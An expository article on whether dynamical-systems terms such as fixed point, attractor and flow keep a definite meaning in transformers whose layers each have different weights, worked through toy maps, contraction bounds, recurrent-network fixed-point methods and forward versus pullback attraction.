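# Do fixed points, attractors and flows make sense in a transformer whose layers are all different?

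## Transformer layers and the vocabulary of dynamical systems

A transformer is a neural network that represents each token in a sequence (a word, word fragment or image patch) by a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current large language models and many image models are transformers. Dynamical systems theory studies how a state changes when a rule acts on it repeatedly, as with a swinging pendulum or an insect population counted once a year. A growing body of research applies this theory to transformers, treating the layer number as time and the vectors, which change at every layer, as the state. The theory's best-known terms, such as fixed point and attractor, come from settings in which the same rule acts forever. A standard transformer has different weights in every layer and usually stops after a few dozen layers, so it is unclear whether those terms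 keep a definite meaning there.

### One layer as one step

Write h(l) for the state that enters layer l. The layer computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

The subscript on f is needed because each layer has its own weights and therefore its own update function. Researchers call the running state the residual stream. It consists of one vector per token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The layer map is the whole operation that takes the residual stream before a layer to the residual stream after it.

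The update has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted average of transformed vectors from the tokens it can attend to. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed from the receiving token matches "keys" computed from those tokens. Several attention heads do this in parallel. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then acts on each token's vector separately. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) gives the combined update as f(h) = Att(h) + MLP(h + Att(h)), so the MLP acts on a state that attention has already changed. Most current models also rescale each vector before it enters either part, and f_l can include that step.

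A single token's vector is usually an incomplete state, because its path through the layers also depends on other tokens. The word "bank" enters the first layer as the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", but it leaves as two different vectors because attention has added information from a different neighbour. In a closed system, the present state determines the future, so the same state always leads to the same future. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) therefore treats a single token's path as a controlled system, meaning one that receives outside input at each step, here from the other tokens. In a language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the first token's path is closed and all the others are open.

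The residual stream of all tokens together is closed in the required sense, because h(l) and the layer number determine everything afterwards. It is also very large. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens is a point with about four million coordinates that moves 32 times.

### Where the reading of depth as time comes from

The idea arose in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, for residual networks, which are image classifiers whose layers also add an update to a running state. E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, began with a differential equation dz/dt = f(t, z). If the equation starts at an input x and runs until a fixed time T, its end point is a function of x, and learning means choosing f so that this function fits the data. E observed that a residual layer, z(l+1) = z(l) + F(z(l), W_l), is the simplest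 way to solve such an equation step by step, with the weights W as a function of time. He added that he was less concerned with the accuracy of this approximation than with how well the system represents data and how well it trains. He proposed a way to design and analyse networks, and did not claim that a given trained network stays close to a smooth curve.

Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, multiplied the update by a step size and asked when a small change to the input stays small. Their criterion for the differential equation requires that the eigenvalues of the matrix governing small changes have no positive real part, and that the weights change slowly enough with depth. They illustrated the eigenvalue condition with networks of ten identical layers acting on pairs of numbers. One choice of weights drove the points apart, another pulled them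 all towards the origin, and a third rotated them and kept their distances. The network that pulled the points inwards was stable but classified badly, because it wiped out the differences between inputs that a classifier needs. Convergence by itself therefore doesn't show that a network is computing anything.

Depth is only one of the ways to define time in a language model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) distinguishes three: the passage through the layers, the training steps that change the weights, and the generation of text one token at a time. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) similarly separates the "vertical" path of a token across layers from the "horizontal" path of the newest token's state across generation steps. A model that repeats the same sentence forever has, loosely speaking, fallen into an attractor of generation, which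 applies the same network at each step and can run for many steps. This repetition is not direct evidence about what happens across the layers.

### The terms, on a one-number example

A toy layer that acts on a single number x is enough to define most of the vocabulary. Let its update be f(x) = 1 − x/2.

A *map* is a rule that takes each state to a next state. The toy layer's map takes x to x + (1 − x/2), which is 1 + x/2. An *orbit*, or trajectory, is the list of states the map produces from a given start. From 0, the toy layer produces 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. A system is *autonomous* if the same map acts at every step and *non-autonomous* if the map depends on the step, as when odd-numbered layers add 1 − x/2 and even-numbered ones add 3 − x/2. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, and researchers have long used their fixed points and nearly fixed "slow points" to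 explain what they compute. A standard transformer has different weights at each layer, so Farid and Jaca et al. both call its path through the layers non-autonomous.

A *fixed point* is a state that a map leaves unchanged. In the example it is 2, since 1 + 2/2 = 2. For any residual layer, the fixed points are exactly the states at which the update is zero. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) explains that attention and the MLP can both be nonzero at a fixed point, as long as the MLP's output cancels what attention has just added.

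An *attractor* is, roughly, a set of states that nearby states approach as time goes to infinity. Standard definitions add that an orbit which starts in the set stays in it, and that no smaller part of the set meets the same conditions. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting states that approach it. In the example, the distance to 2 halves at every step, so the single state 2 is an attractor and its basin is the whole number line. The map that takes x to x³ is more typical because the basin of its attractor, 0, is only the interval between −1 and 1. Its other fixed points, 1 and −1, repel nearby states. An attractor can also be a cycle of several states, or a fractal.

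A *flow* is the continuous-time counterpart of an iterated map, giving a state at every moment rather than only at whole-numbered steps. The equation dx/dt = 1 − x/2 uses the toy layer's update as its rate of change and has the same resting state. Starting from 0, however, the flow reaches about 0.79 at time 1, while the layer reaches 1 after one step.

The *Jacobian* of a layer is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. For the toy layer it is the number 1/2, so a change of 0.01 in the input becomes 0.005 in the output. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes the Jacobian layer by layer in trained language models and uses it as the local linear description of each step. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there lies strictly inside the unit circle of the complex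 plane, because small displacements then die out under repeated application. For a transformer layer, the Jacobian is a product of two factors, one from attention and one from the MLP, each of the form "identity plus derivative".

The term *circuit* comes from a different tradition, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its parts. A circuit is a set of attention heads, MLP neurons or features, and the connections between them, that is said to carry out a given computation. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Fernando and Guitchounts credit such work with identifying what individual components represent, but consider it an open question how a disturbance at one layer grows, shrinks or changes direction as it passes through later ones.

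### Three conditions behind the classical definitions

Between them, the concepts of fixed point, attractor and flow rest on three assumptions: the rule never changes, time is unlimited and, for flows only, time is continuous. Orbits and Jacobians need none of these, only layers smooth enough to differentiate, so they apply to a transformer unchanged. Much of what researchers measure is of this kind, so the dispute is narrower than it may look.

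Fixed points and attractors need the same rule at every step. A single layer map can have a fixed point, but the state passes through that map only once before meeting a different one. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (Li and Altafini, 2026) shows the difference in real models by comparing them with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales it. The vector usually turns towards the matrix's principal eigenvector, the direction that the matrix amplifies most. ALBERT, a language model whose layers all have identical weights, behaves much like this once one drops the MLP and uses a simple form of normalisation, and its tokens line up with one direction. In GPT-2 the matrix differs from layer to layer, so tokens typically turn somewhat towards the current layer's direction but never align perfectly, because the direction changes at the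 next layer.

The standard way to replace the changing rule with a single one is to make the layer number part of the state. The rule "take (l, h) to (l+1, h + f_l(h))" then covers the entire stack. But the layer number rises at every step, so the enlarged system has no fixed point, and theorems about behaviour near fixed points don't apply to it.

The definitions of attractors and basins also assume unlimited time. Suppose one system halves its distance to a target at each step and another keeps 95 per cent of it. Both targets are attractors by definition, but after 32 steps the first system has less than a billionth of its initial distance left, while the second still has about 19 per cent. The classical term does not distinguish these cases, even though the difference between them is what matters most for a model with 32 layers.

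Some architectures that researchers study meet some of these conditions but not others. A looped transformer applies the same layer, or block of layers, repeatedly. An equilibrium model solves directly for a state that one layer map leaves unchanged and uses that state as its output. A neural differential equation replaces the stack of layers with a differential equation in which depth is a continuous variable.

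| Model | One unchanging rule | Unlimited time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | No | No: between 6 and about 100 layers | No |
| Looped transformer | Yes, from one pass through the loop to the next | Possible: the loop can run on, though any actual run ends | No |
| Equilibrium model | Yes, for a given input | In effect: it solves for the resting state | No |
| Neural differential equation, constant weights | Yes | Possible: the equation makes sense beyond the depth used in training | Yes |
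| Neural differential equation, depth-dependent weights | No | No: the weights exist only up to the final depth | Yes |

Sharing weights and making depth continuous are different properties, and a model can have either without the other. A looped transformer moves in discrete jumps and can still have fixed points and attractors in the classical sense; *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves theorems about the fixed points of such autonomous networks. The continuous counterpart of an ordinary residual network, which *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) writes as x′(t) = y(x(t), θ(t)) on a finite interval, moves smoothly, but its rule changes with t because the weights θ do. So even a successful argument that a transformer approximates a differential equation does not establish that it has attractors. Such an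 argument also needs an assumption about how the layer maps vary with depth. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* has to specify this variation in advance as a curve and then take the layers from it, whereas a trained model provides only the layers.

Much of the mathematical theory assumes constant weights. Li and Altafini note that most work on transformers as dynamical systems treats self-attention alone, in continuous time, with a rule that does not change. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) finds complicated recurrent motion in models with constant matrices and tokens confined to ellipses. It leaves open how much of this motion persists in more realistic architectures and whether it does anything useful in trained ones.

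### Three possible answers

One could take the strict view that dynamical terms do not apply to transformers. The definitions require infinite time and a constant rule, and a transformer has neither. On this view, a report of an "attractor" across layers should instead say that certain vectors ended up close together. Anyone who rejects this view should explain what the dynamical term adds.

A more permissive approach is to keep the terms and change their definitions. Farid argues that because a transformer has a small, fixed number of layers, asymptotic notions such as attractors and Lyapunov exponents (the average logarithmic rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink) must give way to finite-time versions when applied to depth. He accepts that some classical theorems no longer hold under the new definitions. He also sorted fifteen dynamical concepts by the evidence for them, and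 found no studies of six of them, including limit cycles and phase transitions, that treat depth as time. Any such redefinition must also avoid being trivial. Every finite stack of layers maps its inputs to some final states, so a finite-time "attractor" has to mean more than the place where the states stopped.

The classical terms may still hold approximately in models that meet conditions one can check. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, give the clearest version of this idea. They write that no settled framework yet interprets transformer depth as a well-characterised flow. They hypothesise that in vision transformers, a few distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce the original model's internal states at every layer to within a stated error. Where that holds, a stretch of separately trained layers behaves much like one repeated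 rule, and it is reasonable to ask where that rule would lead. Haber and Ruthotto's requirement that weights change slowly with depth can also be checked in a trained network. Either condition may hold in some models but not others, or in a model's middle layers but not its first and last ones.

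## Fixed points when every layer is a different map

A standard transformer applies a few dozen different maps, once each, so calling a state a fixed point means little without specifying which map leaves it unchanged. At least four choices of map make sense, and a state that is fixed under one may not be fixed under the others.

### Four meanings of the term

Under the strictest definition, a fixed point is a state that every layer leaves unchanged, so every layer's update must be zero at that state. If the state has n coordinates, a single layer gives n equations in n unknowns, which may well have a solution. A stack of 32 layers gives 32n equations in the same n unknowns, which will almost never have one. Networks without bias terms are a trivial exception because their layers leave the all-zero state unchanged, but no text starts at that state.

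A frozen-layer fixed point is a state that one particular layer map would leave unchanged, no matter how many times the model applied that map. A layer may have one such state, several or none.

Mathematicians who study non-autonomous systems usually replace the fixed point with a whole trajectory, which is a sequence of states p(0), p(1), p(2) and so on. Each map takes one state to the next, and nearby trajectories approach the sequence. Huynh, Kloeden and Pötzsche (2022), in *Forward and pullback dynamics of nonautonomous integrodifference equations*, study populations whose environment changes between generations, and one of their kinds of attractor consists entirely of such sequences. The important points in a steady fluid flow are saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others. Balasuriya (2016), in *Local stable and unstable manifolds and their control in nonautonomous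 finite-time flows*, replaces them in changing flows with "hyperbolic trajectories", which move but keep their attracting and repelling directions.

The notion of an attracting trajectory is loose in a finite stack of layers. If every layer brings states closer together, every trajectory attracts its neighbours, so attraction doesn't single one out. The definition of pullback attraction can single one out by assuming that the system has always been running, but a transformer starts at its first layer.

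Finally, a vector's direction can stay constant while its length grows. Suppose a map doubles the first coordinate of a pair and multiplies the second by 1.5. Its only fixed point is the origin, which repels everything. But if the map is applied repeatedly to the pair (1, 1), the pair turns steadily towards the first axis, and after 32 steps its second coordinate is about a ten-thousandth of its first. Li and Altafini found this kind of alignment in ALBERT. Direction matters in transformers because most current models rescale each vector before a layer processes it, so the layer responds mainly to the direction. But the longer the vector, the less a given update turns it. An update of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns it by about 6 degrees if the vector has length 10, and by about 0.6 degrees if it has length 100. A direction can therefore settle because the vector has grown, without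 any layer turning it towards a particular direction.

### Two alternating layers

Frozen-layer fixed points are the easiest of these to compute, but the state may not be heading for them, as a small example shows. Let layer A halve the state, and let layer B be the earlier toy layer, which halves the state and adds 1. The frozen-layer fixed points are 0 for A and 2 for B. Each is stable by the usual test, with a Jacobian of 1/2.

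If the layers alternate, beginning with A, a start of 10 gives the states 5, 3.5, 1.75, 1.88, 0.94, 1.47, 0.73, 1.37 and so on. They approach an alternation between 4/3, the state that enters A, and 2/3, the state that enters B. Any other start leads to the same alternation, because each layer halves the distance to it.

Neither 0 nor 2 lies on this path. Whenever a layer acts, the state is 4/3 away from that layer's fixed point. If the state were at 0 when layer B acted, B would move it to 1. A followed by B does have a fixed point, because together they form the single map x/4 + 1, which leaves 4/3 unchanged. But this fixed point relies on A and B repeating, and the layers of an ordinary trained model don't repeat.

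The same problem arises in fluid dynamics. At any instant, a changing flow may have points where the velocity is zero. Balasuriya writes that the path traced by such points has no significant meaning for how fluid moves, because the points don't travel with the fluid and have no stable and unstable directions in the required sense. Branicki and Wiggins (2009), in *Finite-time Lagrangian transport analysis*, agree that these paths are not generally trajectories, but an iterative algorithm can use one as a first guess and, where it converges, arrive at a true hyperbolic trajectory.

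### When frozen fixed points do guide the path

The guess is good if each layer moves the state strongly toward its fixed point and the fixed point moves slowly from layer to layer. Suppose every layer map is a contraction with a factor c below 1, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two states to at most c times what it was. Each layer then has exactly one fixed point. Let e_l be the distance between the state entering layer l and that layer's fixed point, and suppose the fixed point moves by at most d from one layer to the next.

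Layer l leaves its own fixed point in place, so it brings the state to within c·e_l of that point. The next layer's fixed point is at most d away from there, which gives

e_(l+1) ≤ c·e_l + d

Applying this L times gives

e_L ≤ c^L·e_0 + d·(1 + c + c² + … + c^(L−1))

The first term is what remains of the initial error. The sum approaches 1/(1 − c), so in the long run the lag is at most d/(1 − c).

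Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2018), in *Asynchronous and Distributed Tracking of Time-Varying Fixed Points*, prove a more general version for real-time optimisation, where the problem may change before a computer can do more than one iteration on it. A transformer likewise applies each map only once. In their version, each map can have its own contraction factor, and the fraction of the initial error that remains is at most the product of these factors. The result also covers maps known only approximately. If each map is off by at most a, the bound becomes (d + a)/(1 − c), which is useful for studying a simplified version of a layer.

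The numbers depend heavily on c. In the table, d = 0.1 and the fixed point moves steadily in one direction, so it travels 3.2 over 32 steps.

| Contraction factor c | Lag in the long run | Lag after 32 steps, starting from none | Share of initial error left after 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | less than a billionth |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 2.8 | 72% |

With c = 0.5, the state follows close behind the frozen fixed points, so knowing only those points is enough to predict its path well. With c = 0.95, the state ends up behind the fixed point by half the distance the fixed point has moved. With c = 0.99, the state hardly follows the fixed points.

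The bound on these lags can be reached exactly. *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (2024) gives a one-dimensional example in which a minimum shifts by the same distance d at every step while gradient descent follows it. If descent starts d/(1 − c) behind the minimum, it stays that far behind. In the alternating example, the bound is 4 but the true gap is 4/3, because the fixed point keeps jumping back instead of moving on. The frozen points are only 2 apart, so a gap of either size rules them out as guides.

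The lag can be large even when neighbouring layers do similar things. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the distance between the fixed points of two maps by η/(1 − c) when the maps differ by at most η on every state. With c = 0.95, two layers whose outputs never differ by more than 0.005 can have fixed points 0.1 apart. Combining the two bounds gives a lag of up to η/(1 − c)², which is 4η for c = 0.5 and 400η for c = 0.95.

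A model that halved all distances at every layer would erase the differences between its inputs, like Haber and Ruthotto's inward-pulling network, so a useful model can't work like this throughout. A residual layer also doesn't contract in every direction if it never writes to some direction, because the skip connection carries differences along that direction through unchanged. More realistically, layers might contract in some directions and preserve differences in others. The lag bound can then apply to the contracting directions, provided the preserved ones don't feed into them too strongly.

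Real layers may also have several fixed points. In *Attractor metadynamics in terms of target points in slow–fast systems*, Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2016) handle this by tracking the one where the current state would settle, which they call the target point. They simulate a recurrent network of three neurons whose activity changes quickly and whose thresholds change slowly, and find the target point at each moment by freezing the thresholds and letting the activity settle. They then vary how slowly the thresholds change. In one regime, the average distance between the activity and its target shrinks in proportion to the speed of the thresholds, and the activity follows its target closely except when the target jumps to a different branch of fixed points. In the other, the distance stays much the same however slow the thresholds are, so the activity has effectively decoupled from the targets.

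One can compute a target point for a transformer layer by applying that layer repeatedly, starting from the state that enters it, if the result settles. Comparing regimes is harder because Wernecke and colleagues could make the thresholds change more slowly, whereas a trained model has one set of layers and no setting that makes them change more gradually. One can still measure the state's distance to the target and compare it with how far the target moves per layer.

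### Adding the layer number to the state

Two formal constructions are meant to restore ordinary fixed points without any condition on c or d. One makes the layer number part of the state, but it fails because that number rises at every step. *Limitations of the asymptotic approach to dynamics* (2018) calls it a severe misconception that this construction brings non-autonomous systems under the standard theory. That theory is mainly about bounded objects such as fixed points and periodic orbits, and the enlarged system has none because every solution goes to infinity. In a 32-layer transformer, solutions instead end at layer 32, because the rule is not defined after that.

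Bounded objects are possible again if the added variable stays within limits. If the rule repeats, one can count time up to the length of the period and then start again. Longo, Queirolo and Kuehn (2024) point out in *On the transition between autonomous and nonautonomous systems* that an equilibrium then becomes a periodic orbit of the enlarged system. The alternating layers give the orbit (A, 4/3), (B, 2/3), (A, 4/3) and so on. A model that passes through 32 different layers once has no period, so time cannot be counted this way.

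Another way to recover fixed points applies to rules that change for a while and then settle. *Compactification for Asymptotically Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (2020) replaces time with a variable that runs from −1 to 1, with the ends corresponding to the infinite past and future. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) uses the same method to study systems that lose stability because their conditions change too fast. The fixed points lie at the ends of the interval and belong to the limiting rules. Applying this to a transformer requires inventing layers after the last one. Repeating the last layer forever gives that layer's own fixed points, while adding layers that do nothing makes every state a fixed point. The trained weights provide no basis for choosing between these extensions.

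### New coordinates at every layer

The other construction changes the description of the state. In the alternating example, if y is the state minus 4/3 when it enters A and the state minus 2/3 when it enters B, then both layers map y to y/2, which has the fixed point 0. The trajectory that moved between 4/3 and 2/3 is now an ordinary fixed point, and the old fixed points at 0 and 2 are no longer fixed.

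This may not be an improvement, because the same freedom can make every state a fixed point. Suppose we label each state with the input that produced it. A followed by B turns x into x/4 + 1, so the state 1.5 after two layers gets the label 2. A state keeps its label as it moves through the stack, so every layer is the identity in these coordinates. Contraction disappears too, because halving becomes the identity. This works for any finite sequence of invertible maps, but if a layer merges two states, no relabelling can separate them. *Limitations of the asymptotic approach to dynamics* states more generally that time-dependent coordinates can turn any non-autonomous system in continuous time into any other of the same dimension.

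A claim about frozen-layer fixed points therefore needs one coordinate system for all layers and a reason for choosing it. The best reason is the skip connection, which carries h(l) into h(l+1) and adds the update. What an early layer writes in some direction stays in that direction until a later layer changes it, so an attention head twenty layers later can read it there. Rotating the coordinates only after layer 10 loses this property, because the skip connection is no longer the identity where the coordinates change. Rotating them in the same way at every layer keeps the skip connection as the identity, and the frozen fixed points rotate with the coordinates.

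The formula h + f(h) doesn't prove this on its own, because any map can be written in that form, including the relabelled ones, by calling the difference between output and input an "update". The argument holds only if later layers read old information in its original direction, which depends on the model's weights. A layer could erase a feature and write it back along a different direction. The common coordinates would then show a change even though the feature had stayed the same.

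The skip connection also determines directions better than it determines the origin. If researchers subtract a different constant vector at each layer, differences between states still pass through the connection unchanged, and only the constant part of each update changes. They do this whenever they subtract each layer's average activation before plotting or fitting anything. As the alternating layers show, this can move the fixed points. The rescaling step before each layer is a reason to keep the original origin, because it usually depends on a vector's length measured from that origin or a point close to it.

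The unembedding matrix might also tie a language model's layers together. It converts the last layer's output vectors into scores for possible next tokens, and researchers often apply it to the states of earlier layers as well, a technique known as the logit lens. But standard training only requires the matrix to work on the last layer's output, so its existence doesn't show that earlier layers use the same coordinates. Sensible readings at an earlier layer are some evidence that they do. If the readings improve a great deal when researchers fit a separate linear correction for each layer, the coordinates have probably drifted. Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start, which links the two ends of the stack but doesn't constrain the layers between them.

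Oceanographers have had a similar argument about points where the water is momentarily at rest. The location of these points depends on how the observer is moving, while trajectories remain trajectories in every frame of reference. Branicki and Wiggins still think it unjustified to dismiss the rest points for this reason. Oceanographers measure currents in a fixed frame, and in that frame the points have historically helped to describe what they observe. The skip connection gives the residual stream something like a fixed frame. This can justify reporting frozen-layer fixed points as a description in that frame, but it doesn't make them trajectories.

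### Recurrent networks have changing inputs too

One objection to this caution is that transformers should be no different from recurrent networks, which researchers have explained through fixed points for over a decade. A recurrent network's map also changes from step to step, because the network reads a new input at each step.

The standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, who write a trained network as a differential equation, dx/dt = F(x), with the input either left out or held constant. They then look for states that minimise

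q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

Since F(x) is the velocity of the state, q is half the squared speed, and it is zero exactly at the fixed points. Running a network forwards finds only attractors, and running it backwards finds only points that repel in every direction. Minimising q finds saddles as well. Sussillo and Barak start the search from many states that the network visits while doing its task, and also keep slow points, where q is small but not zero. A linear approximation can still work near a slow point if its linear term is larger than both the speed there and the quadratic term.

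One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 units and had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input lines. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each possible memory, and most of the others were saddles between them. As they gradually raised the strength of a pulse from zero, the network's path came closer and closer to a saddle before it switched to the new memory. They left the input out of the search, which is reasonable here because the input is zero most of the time, and between pulses the network is the same as the frozen network.

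A second network received a constant input that specified which of 51 frequencies to produce. Holding the input at the value for each frequency revealed a corresponding fixed point, and none of these points exists without the input. The oscillating path stays far from its fixed point, yet the linear approximation at that point gives the right frequency. So a fixed point can help explain a path that never reaches it. Here, however, the frozen map acts along the entire path, which was not true of the alternating layers.

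A third network computed a running average of the last two pulses and stored the two values on a plane made up almost entirely of slow points. Sussillo and Barak ran it for 1,000 seconds to map the drift across this plane. Over a normal trial of about 30 seconds, the drifting states were effectively fixed. A model with a few dozen layers needs a similar criterion that compares the speed of drift with the length of the run.

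In all three tasks, the input is absent or constant for long stretches. Sussillo and Barak mention time-varying inputs as a possible extension of their method. A network that reads a sentence gets a new word at every step, but *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) still searches for approximate fixed points at zero input, and *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) does the same from 10,000 starting states. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) describes a procedure that finds fixed points under a constant input, linearises around them, and then examines how changing inputs alter the linear approximation. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) still uses the basic search, without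 input or noise, and accepts a state once its version of q falls below 10⁻¹⁰.

Formally, a transformer fits the same scheme. If we write each layer as F(h, θ_l) and treat the weights θ_l as an input, freezing a layer is a case of freezing an input. The objection is right that no definition separates freezing a layer from freezing an input. But the frozen map is closer to how a recurrent network runs than to how a transformer runs. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so one can hold its input constant and observe the result without altering the network. Repeating layer 12 of a transformer creates a different network, in which layer 12 soon receives states unlike any it received in training.

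Changing a layer also changes more than changing an input does. In Sussillo and Barak's equation, the input adds a vector to the velocity without changing the derivatives at a given state. In networks with gates, the input also affects the derivatives, but the recurrent weights stay the same. A new transformer layer has a new update and new derivatives at every state, so stability under layer 12 doesn't guarantee stability under layer 13. Following a single token requires freezing both the layer's weights and the vectors of the other tokens. Those vectors are closer than the weights to the input of a recurrent network.

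The speed function loses some of its meaning for the same reason. For layer l it is ½|f_l(h)|², half the squared size of the layer's update. In a recurrent network with a constant input, a slow state will still be slow at the next step. In a transformer, a low value only means that this layer changes this state little. In the alternating example, layer A has zero speed at 0, but layer B moves that state by 1. To look for states that stay put over a stretch of layers, one can minimise the sum of the layers' speed functions. For A and B the minimum is 1/4, at h = 1, so no state stays put under both layers. In the long run the path alternates between 2/3 and 4/3, on either side of 1.

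## Attractors when the rule changes and the layers run out

No state stays fixed under both of the alternating layers, but every starting state converges to the same alternation between 4/3 and 2/3. States can therefore converge to something that keeps moving. Mathematicians define this convergence in two ways, one by taking the end time to the infinite future and the other by taking the start time to the infinite past. Both limits require infinitely many layers, and a transformer has only a few dozen.

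### Forward and pullback attraction

Let F_k be the map that acts at step k. A *process* φ takes a state x at step s to the state it becomes at step t:

φ(t, s, x) = F_(t−1)(… F_(s+1)(F_s(x)) …) for s < t, and φ(s, s, x) = x

Where a given point ends up depends only on the number of steps t − s in an autonomous system, but also on the starting step s in a non-autonomous one. With the alternating layers, two steps take 0 to 1 if A acts first and to 1/2 if B acts first.

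Because the target may move from step to step, an attractor is now a family of sets M_k, one for each step. The family is *invariant* if each map carries its set exactly onto the next, F_k(M_k) = M_(k+1). *Limitations of pullback attractors for processes* (Kloeden, Pötzsche and Rasmussen, 2011) shows that such a family consists of *entire solutions*, which are trajectories with no first or last step. If the alternating layers continued forever in both directions, M_k would contain only 4/3 before each A and only 2/3 before each B.

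Write φ(t, s, D) for the set of states that a set D becomes, and dist(X, Y) for the largest distance from any point of X to the nearest point of Y. The family attracts *forward* if, for every bounded set D and every starting step s,

dist(φ(t, s, D), M_t) → 0 as t → ∞

It attracts in the *pullback* sense if, for every bounded set D and every end step t,

dist(φ(t, s, D), M_t) → 0 as s → −∞

Forward attraction describes where a system goes as it runs on from a fixed start, while pullback attraction compares, at a fixed end, runs that started earlier and earlier. Each run still moves forward in time in both cases. Huynh and colleagues therefore call forward attraction a moving-target problem and pullback attraction a fixed-target problem. A forward or pullback attractor is an invariant family of compact sets that attracts in the corresponding sense. Kloeden and colleagues also require a pullback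 attractor to stay within one bound at all steps, which makes it unique. Longo and colleagues point out that the two kinds of attraction are indistinguishable in an autonomous system.

### One kind without the other

A system whose state is a single number can have a pullback attractor without a forward attractor, or the reverse. Kloeden and colleagues use a map that multiplies the state by one factor before step 0 and by another from step 0 onwards. With factors of 1/2 and then 2, a state of 1 at step −10 shrinks to 1/1024 by step 0 and grows back to 8/1024 by step 3. If it starts at step −20 instead, it is only about 0.000008 at step 3. The earlier the start, the closer the state at step 3 is to 0, so the family with M_k = {0} is a pullback attractor. It isn't a forward attractor, because every nonzero state doubles at each step from step 0 onwards.

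With the factors reversed, states double before step 0 and halve afterwards. Every state then approaches 0, so 0 is a forward attractor. Pullback attraction fails because an earlier start gives a larger state at step 0. The forward attractor isn't unique, because the distance between any two trajectories shrinks to 0, so the trajectory that passes through 5 at step 0 attracts all others too.

Kloeden and colleagues also give an example that looks more like a computation. The map takes x to λx/(1 + |x|), with λ = 2/3 before step 0 and λ = 1.5 afterwards. Its pullback attractor is again just 0, but from step 0 onwards every positive state approaches 0.5 and every negative state approaches −0.5. The system therefore sorts states by their sign, but its pullback attractor contains neither of the values they approach. Huynh, Kloeden and Pötzsche (2022) note more generally, in *Numerical dynamics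 of integrodifference equations*, that systems with the same pullback attractor can have totally different futures.

Forward attractors can also miss where states end up, because they must be invariant. Suppose the map at step k takes x to x/2 + (1/2)^k. All states approach 0, yet 0 is not a solution, since the map at step k moves it to (1/2)^k. For such cases, Huynh and colleagues use a *forward limit set*, which contains the states that trajectories approach and need not be invariant. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a network's states end up somewhere, but it still requires an infinite future and bounded trajectories. *Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends* (2025) mentions a simple system with no bounded solutions after time 0, which therefore has no forward limit set in the usual sense. A residual stream that kept growing in length through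 endless layers would have the same problem.

### A network with layers 0 to L

In a network with layers 0 to L, the process φ(t, s, x) exists only for 0 ≤ s ≤ t ≤ L + 1. Huynh and colleagues require times with no lower limit for pullback attraction, which would take infinitely many earlier layers, and times with no upper limit for forward attraction, which would take infinitely many later ones. The network has neither, so the definitions don't classify it as attracting or non-attracting.

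Without the limits, the definitions are too easy to satisfy. Any set of starting states, together with its images at later layers, is an invariant family. The other standard description of a pullback attractor has the same problem. Kloeden and colleagues prove that a state belongs to the attractor exactly when it lies on a bounded entire solution, which requires an infinite history. This requirement can be demanding. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) considers a map that takes x to tanh(μx), with μ between 0 and 1. Any nonzero state, traced backwards, leaves the interval from −1 to 1 after finitely many steps, so only 0 has an infinite history. In a transformer, every state that an input produces has a complete history back to layer 0, so requiring a history only over the real layers excludes nothing.

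Mathematicians have good reasons to prefer pullback attraction in other systems. Zelik (2022), in *Attractors. Then and now*, uses it to extend the theory of attractors to equations that change over time, and *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) calls it the more fundamental kind of attraction. Janson and Kloeden (2018), in *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields*, find it useful for a model of the brain whose future inputs are unknown, because it relies only on the past. That advantage doesn't apply to a transformer, because its later layers are known and it has no layers before the first.

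Kloeden and colleagues recover the missing future behaviour in their examples by including the whole sequence of maps in the state and shifting it one place at each step. This larger system is called a skew product flow, and under suitable conditions its pullback attractor also covers behaviour in the distant future. But the shifted sequence is infinite in both directions, so a transformer's finite sequence of layers would first need to be extended.

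### Inventing the missing layers

Janson and Kloeden describe how to supply an artificial past by freezing the rule at its initial form for all earlier times. The frozen system has an ordinary attractor. Applying the real, changing rule to that attractor from the true starting time onward gives the pullback attractor at each later time. The method is mathematically sound, but the result depends on the past one invents.

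In the alternating example, the pullback attractor depends heavily on which layers are assumed to come before the real ones. Suppose a stack has 32 alternating layers, beginning with A, and we extend it backwards forever without changing those 32. If every earlier layer is A, the attractor's value at the input to the first real layer is 0. If every earlier layer is B, the value is 2. If the alternation continues backwards, the value is 4/3.

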